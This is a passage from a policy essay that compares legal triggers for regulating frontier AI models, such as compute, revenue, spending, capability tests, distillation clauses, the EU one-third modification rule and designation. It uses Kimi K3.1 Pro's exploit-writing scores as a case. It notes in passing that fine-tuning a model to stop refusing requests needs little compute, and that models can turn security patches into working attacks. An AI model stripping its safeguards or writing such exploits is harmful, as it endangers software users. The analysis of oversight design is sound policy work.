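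Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from a middle stage of training and from the reinforcement-learning tasks. According to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit-writing test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Maier called the company's account unusually frank for a product launch.

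The Next Web reported that K3 had scored only 33%. Removing the training material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the gain since K3, probably because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at attacking software. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the removed material.

Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the skill and publishing the result. But a capability trigger set at 75% on this test would have covered the model both before and after the removal. A compute threshold would have missed the rise from 33% unless the added training raised the model's total training compute above the threshold.

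### One small company under every trigger

Suppose a company with 40 employees spends $60 million a year on AI and has $20 million in revenue. It trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights. The model can write working exploits about as well as the best closed models could six months earlier.

| Trigger | Is the model or company covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | No | It used half that amount |
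| American state thresholds of 10^26 FLOP | No | It used a twentieth of that amount |
| Absolute level of hacking ability | Yes, if somebody tests it | The level doesn't depend on cost |
| EU standard of matching the most advanced models | Probably not | It is six months behind |
| Frontier Model Forum's definition | Probably, if somebody tests it | It may beat every model that is at least a year old |
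| American pre-release review | No | The review reportedly covers only closed models |
| $1 billion in yearly AI spending | No | It spends $60 million |
| $500 million in yearly revenue | No | It has $20 million |
| 45 million monthly users | No | Nobody can count the private copies |
| Management-system mandate | Only if the mandate has another trigger that covers it | The mandate doesn't decide who needs a plan |

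Only the capability triggers cover this model, and they work only if somebody tests it. The European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold probably wouldn't help, because this model is six months behind the most advanced ones.

Size triggers work better for the companies that now make the strongest cheap models. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion by August 2026, up from $300 million in June, according to Bloomberg figures in 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). If that pace continues, Moonshot will exceed California's revenue threshold, but it could still avoid California's law by training its models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

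Developers can also spend more on research than on a cheap final training run, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, so a trigger based on total research spending should cover some developers that a compute threshold misses. But a $1 billion spending threshold would still miss many of them. Epoch AI also expects that, in theory, followers need fewer experiments than leaders because they can copy what worked.

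### New York's clause on distilled models

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation directly. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a smaller model if the developer had used one of those models, or its outputs, to give the smaller one similar abilities at a compute cost above $5 million.

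The clause covered models distilled from a frontier model, so a developer couldn't escape the law by shrinking its best model. But the Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. If a small company had distilled somebody else's model for $6 million, the result would have counted as a frontier model, but the company would have had no duties under the Act. In practice, the clause mostly affected smaller versions of the leading companies' own models.

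The clause would also have been hard to enforce against outsiders. The internet contains a lot of AI-written text, so a developer might unknowingly train on a frontier model's outputs. The clause apparently didn't apply if a company distilled a model that was already a distilled copy, because the teacher had to exceed 10^26 operations.

New York removed its distillation clause in the March 2026 amendments, when it adopted California's definition, the Center for Data Innovation reports. California's definition counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training, which helps with heavily modified models, but it has no provision for the compute used to train a teacher model. A revised clause could have dropped the $100 million condition and applied to developers that knowingly collected a frontier model's outputs on a large scale. The teacher's developer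 could often supply evidence of this collection, because it keeps records of unusually heavy use.

### Europe's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original model's training compute takes on a provider's duties, but only for its modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of a legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24.

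The rule exempts thousands of companies that make small changes to a model, such as teaching it their product names. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the one-third level at first.

But because the limit is a fraction, it rises with the size of the original. For Kimi K2.5, it is about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. For K3, on the rough estimate above, it is about 6.3 × 10^24. A company could therefore use more computation to modify K3 than Moonshot used to train K2.5 from scratch and still not count as a provider.

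Several companies could also modify a model in turn. Suppose training the original model took 5 × 10^24 operations, and three companies each add 30% to the running total. The final total is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. None of the three companies crossed the one-third limit, and the original developer released a model below the threshold.

The rule also applies equally to harmless and dangerous modifications. Training a model to stop refusing requests, for example, would take far less compute than the one-third limit. A limit set at a fixed amount of added compute would at least not rise with the base model's compute. To cover dangerous changes that take little compute, the law would need a trigger based on the modifier's purpose or the finished model's abilities.

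### Whether early scrutiny buys time

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these gaps. They expect new abilities to keep appearing first in the largest training runs, as do Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors. If that holds, officials who monitor those runs will have time to prepare before cheaper models gain the same abilities.

The record so far supports them. Raschka lists four major open-weight models that trailed closed ones by 71 to 175 days at release. This compares open models with closed ones rather than cheap models with expensive ones, but the developers of the leading closed models generally have far more chips. The commentator Somaia, quoted in The Decoder's report on K3, is more sceptical of the advantage this gives them and argues that a talented small laboratory can "compress the compute" needed for a frontier model.

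The warning time is usually longer than the lag between releases. Officials can start watching a large model before its training begins, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company tests a model for two months before release and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, officials have five months to prepare.

Five months is enough time to warn hospitals and banks and to let software companies use the new model to find flaws in their own products, but not to change most laws. The review of a new EU threshold alone can take six months. Early scrutiny therefore helps most if the law already specifies what officials must do when they find a dangerous ability.

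Defenders also have to use the time. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The best closed models may have been able to do this months earlier, but that warning did little to help users whose browsers still lacked the fix. Extra months would help less against biological weapons, though laboratories could use the time to start screening orders for dangerous DNA.

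A law could also lengthen followers' lag behind the leading companies by requiring companies above the compute threshold to detect customers who collect outputs for distillation. This would slow followers who use distillation, but not those who rely on better algorithms or modify a model that is already public.

Officials may get another chance to test an open-weight model if its developer hosts it before publishing the weights. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available on its own servers on 24 October and published the weights 11 days later. Officials who already knew which hacking abilities to look for could have tested the hosted model during those 11 days, but none of the compute-threshold laws in force required Moonshot to wait for the results.

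## Combining triggers: presumptions, designation and automatic revision

Every trigger on its own misses some dangerous models, so several groups of experts want laws to combine triggers. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars for advice on governing AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), agreed with earlier researchers that "a single threshold metric is inadequate for governance". Brundage and colleagues also see problems with relying on one threshold, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to supplement compute with other measures over time.

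### The California comparison

Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold.

| Kind of threshold | Example | When a developer knows its status | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | At any time | Generally undesirable |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training | Not to be used alone; best as a first filter |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After development | Promising, if people can agree which tests to trust |
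| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but developers may lack the figures |

They recommend starting from the law's purpose. Legislators who want to protect start-ups can exempt small firms, while those who want to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill should look at test results for that skill. Drafters should then check how early a developer can know whether the rule applies to it, how easy the trigger is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the measurement.

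New York City's law on hiring software shows why outside verification matters. The law required employers to publish a bias audit if their software was covered, but employers decided for themselves whether it was. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18.

Criticism of developer thresholds is mainly about general measures of business size. Bommasani and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Anthropic have few employees for their influence, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold for AI spending largely avoids that problem. California's legislature nevertheless chose training compute and revenue for SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the study appeared.

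### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. Requiring both conditions narrows coverage, and accepting either widens it. Suppose there are 100 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones. Suppose also that two triggers each flag 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

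| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Either trigger used alone | 80 | 180 |
| Both conditions required | 64 | 36 |
| Either condition enough | 96 | 324 |

Requiring a model to meet every trigger suits a heavy duty, such as a licence, because it spares most harmless models. A light duty, such as a short test, can apply to any model that meets at least one trigger, since this rule misses very few dangerous models.

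The choice also affects how easily developers can game the rule. A developer can escape an "and" rule by avoiding just one condition, whichever is easiest. For example, a developer with $600 million in revenue that plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations can avoid California's heavier duties by stopping just below 10^26. Under an "or" rule, it would also have to give up more than $100 million in revenue.

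Adding triggers helps much less if they all miss the same models. The small company in the previous section fell below every threshold for compute, spending, revenue and users, so joining all four with "or" would still leave its model out. To cover it, the law would have to add a trigger that doesn't depend on size, such as a capability test.

In 2025, American merger law required companies to report a deal worth between $126.4 million and $505.8 million only if the companies also exceeded certain sizes. They had to report a larger deal whatever their size. An AI law could similarly combine compute with spending for mid-sized models and use compute alone for the largest.

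"Or" can also join triggers for different risks. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that a widely used chatbot with a political bias could gradually shift public opinion even if its abilities were ordinary. They don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A model covered only because it is widely used should therefore be tested for bias, but its developer shouldn't have to guard the weights as if they could help someone build a weapon.

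### Rebuttal and designation in Europe

The EU AI Act has two ways of correcting its compute threshold's mistakes: rebuttal by the developer and designation by the European Commission.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how rebuttal works. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. It can attach evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while officials decide. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe. If it accepts the rebuttal, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

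Rebuttal can distinguish between models that used similar compute but differ in capability. If today's leading models use about 10^27 operations in training, the developer of a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^25 has a good case for exemption. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro may have used a similar amount, but it trails the best closed models by only about three months, so Moonshot's case would be much weaker.

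Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for designation, including a model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. The recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, call for an overall assessment of these criteria. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which could help the Commission cover a model whose abilities depend on long reasoning. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that officials have overlooked. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a designated developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models.

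The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. It gained its enforcement powers only in August. These include fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

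Staffing may limit how often the Commission designates models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. These staff also have to supervise the developers already covered, and to designate a small developer's model, they would have to notice it, test it and defend the decision.

### How naming financial firms worked

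The United States has more experience with designation in finance. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, place a large non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. Legislators were thinking of firms like the insurer AIG, which had needed a huge government rescue.

The council first narrowed the field to companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It then studied these companies individually. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in December 2014.

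GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, is the best example of designation changing a company's conduct. It sold businesses, cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, which can disappear in a panic. The council removed it from the list in June 2016. Designation wasn't the only reason for these changes, because General Electric also wanted to return to manufacturing and faced pressure from investors. But GE Capital left the list by reducing the risks that had put it there, unlike the French firms that avoided their duties by misreporting their headcount.

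MetLife sued instead. In March 2016, a federal judge cancelled its designation because the council had departed from its own guidance without explanation. Under that guidance, the council was supposed to assess how vulnerable the company was to financial distress, but it had assumed the distress and studied its effects. The judge also held that the council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the case under a new administration in 2018. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, which left the list empty.

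An AI regulator could face the same difficulty, because nobody can confidently estimate how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe. Zalando and Amazon lost their challenges in Europe partly because the Commission had to show only that they had more than a set number of users. The courts applied different laws, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that designations based on judgement are easier to challenge. A statute could reduce the problem by stating that officials need to show only that a model has a specified capability, not how likely someone is to misuse it.

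### Thresholds that move by formula

Designation corrects mistakes one model at a time, but a formula can keep the threshold current without waiting for officials to agree on a new number. The American merger-reporting threshold stayed at $15 million from 1976 until 2001. By then, inflation had reduced its value by about two-thirds, and companies were reporting nearly 5,000 deals a year. When Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, it also required yearly adjustments for economic growth, starting in 2005. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million without Congress voting on it again.

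Yearly indexing preserved the threshold's relative level but couldn't correct it if Congress had set it wrong. Wollmann found that mergers between competitors rose sharply once they no longer had to be reported, which suggests that Congress set the threshold too high in 2001.

An AI law would need a different index, because training compute grows much faster than the economy. It could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest recent training run. The European Commission already describes its aim as singling out the most advanced models, so such a formula would suit the EU. The regulator would need confidential reports from developers. It should also avoid basing the threshold on one company's training run, because a single wasteful run would raise the threshold for everyone. The median of the five leading developers' largest runs would be safer.

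However, a relative threshold moves away from any fixed level of danger. Suppose the largest training runs grow threefold a year, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. In 2027, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a model that just reaches it has a dangerous skill. By 2029, a developer could produce the same skill with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but the threshold would have risen to 9 × 10^26, which is 81 times higher. A fixed threshold would be only nine times higher. A relative threshold can identify the leading models, but it should never be the only test of whether the law covers a model.

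### Expiry dates

Legislators can also make a rule expire unless they renew it. An expiry date forces them to reconsider an old threshold, but they may not agree on a better one.

America's security programme for chemical plants shows the danger of legal authority that expires unless lawmakers renew it. Plants holding more than a set quantity of certain chemicals had to submit information, and officials then decided which ones were high-risk. More than 40,000 sites submitted information, and about 3,200 ended up with security duties. An AI law might similarly combine a simple quantity threshold with individual review. The programme's authority expired in July 2023 because one senator blocked a quick vote on an extension that the House had passed 409 to 1. The security duties lapsed too, although no one had shown that the plants had become safer.

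The law behind American export controls expired in 1994 and again in 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. The expiry date did not lead to a timely review.

It would be safer for an AI law to let its numerical threshold expire than to let its duties expire. If officials missed the deadline for setting a new threshold, a formula in the statute could set it.

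### An illustrative layered rule

The following rule combines these parts. Its numbers are only examples.

- **Screening:** A developer that plans to release a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 operations must run a short standard test. It sends the results to the regulator at least 14 days before release.
- **Full testing:** Outside evaluators must check the model if it exceeds a tenth of the leading developers' recent training compute, if its developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, or if it reaches a set score in screening. A developer that meets the compute or spending condition must also protect the weights during training. It can rebut the presumption that its model needs full testing.
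- **Safeguards:** The developer must add safeguards only if full testing finds a specified dangerous capability. This level stays fixed when rival models improve.
- **Designation:** The regulator can require full testing of any other model by name. It must publish its reasons, and the decision expires after a year unless it renews it.

The regulator recalculates the relative compute threshold every January and applies it only to training runs that begin afterwards. The 10^24 figure expires every two years. If the regulator hasn't replaced it by then, it falls according to a formula based on improvements in training efficiency.

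### Applying it to the two difficult models

The inference-heavy model used 3 × 10^25 operations in training and needs 100 times the usual inference to perform at its best. Its developer spends $300 million a year. The cheap open-weight model used 5 × 10^24 operations, and its developer spends $60 million. If the leading runs use 10^27 operations, the relative threshold is 10^26.

| Part of the rule | Inference-heavy model | Cheap open-weight model | When the developer knows |
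|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations for screening | Covered | Covered | Before training |
| 10^26 operations for full testing | Not covered | Not covered | Before training |
| $1 billion in yearly AI spending | Not covered | Not covered | Before training |
| Screening score | Covered if the test allows enough inference | Probably covered | After training, before release |
| Designation | Possible | Possible, but weak after release | When the regulator decides |

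The outcome for both models depends mostly on the screening score, which can change with the budget allowed per task. The inference-heavy model might fall short of the threshold at $10 per task but reach it at $100. Running 200 tasks at $100 each would cost $20,000 per model, so screening 200 models a year would cost $4 million.

The 14 days before release are essential for the cheap model. If screening shows that it can write working exploits, the developer must wait for full testing before releasing it. Designating the model after publication could still bind its developer and perhaps hosting companies, but not someone running a private copy.

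This coverage wouldn't last unless the thresholds were revised. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about 18 months another developer could match the cheap model with less than 10^24 operations. The screening threshold therefore has to fall while the relative threshold for full testing rises. Screening would also miss someone who used very little compute to modify a released model, and a developer willing to ignore the law could publish its weights abroad.

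The layered rule would make the law less predictable for both companies. They know before training that they are exempt under California's threshold, but now they would know only that they must run a screening test, and they might learn two weeks before a planned launch that they need full testing. They could reduce this uncertainty by running a public practice version of the test on saved copies of their models during training. Designation would still be hard to predict, which is a good reason to use it rarely.

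### Complexity and discretion

A rule with this many parts would be harder to understand than a single number, and a large company could afford better lawyers to interpret it. Each part would also need maintenance. The Center for Data Innovation already expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge, and if every jurisdiction wrote its own multi-part rule, a developer might need several different screening tests for one release.

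Much of this complexity would fall on the regulator, though. A small developer would have to answer one question about compute and, if necessary, run one short test. Only models that met a further condition would face the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions, which would help when a harmless model crossed a threshold by accident. They also warn that a threshold for compulsory audits can encourage auditors to produce poor work in bulk, which is a reason to start with a high screening threshold and lower it as more qualified evaluators become available.

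Discretion is harder to defend, because a government could designate a developer's models to punish it in a dispute, or designate none to please the industry. Requirements to publish reasons, meet deadlines and renew each decision would make punitive designations easier to challenge in court. They would do little about inaction, because a company can sue over a designation but usually nobody can force a regulator to make one. An automatic screening test is better protection against inaction, since it would send a dangerous model to full testing even if officials preferred not to act.
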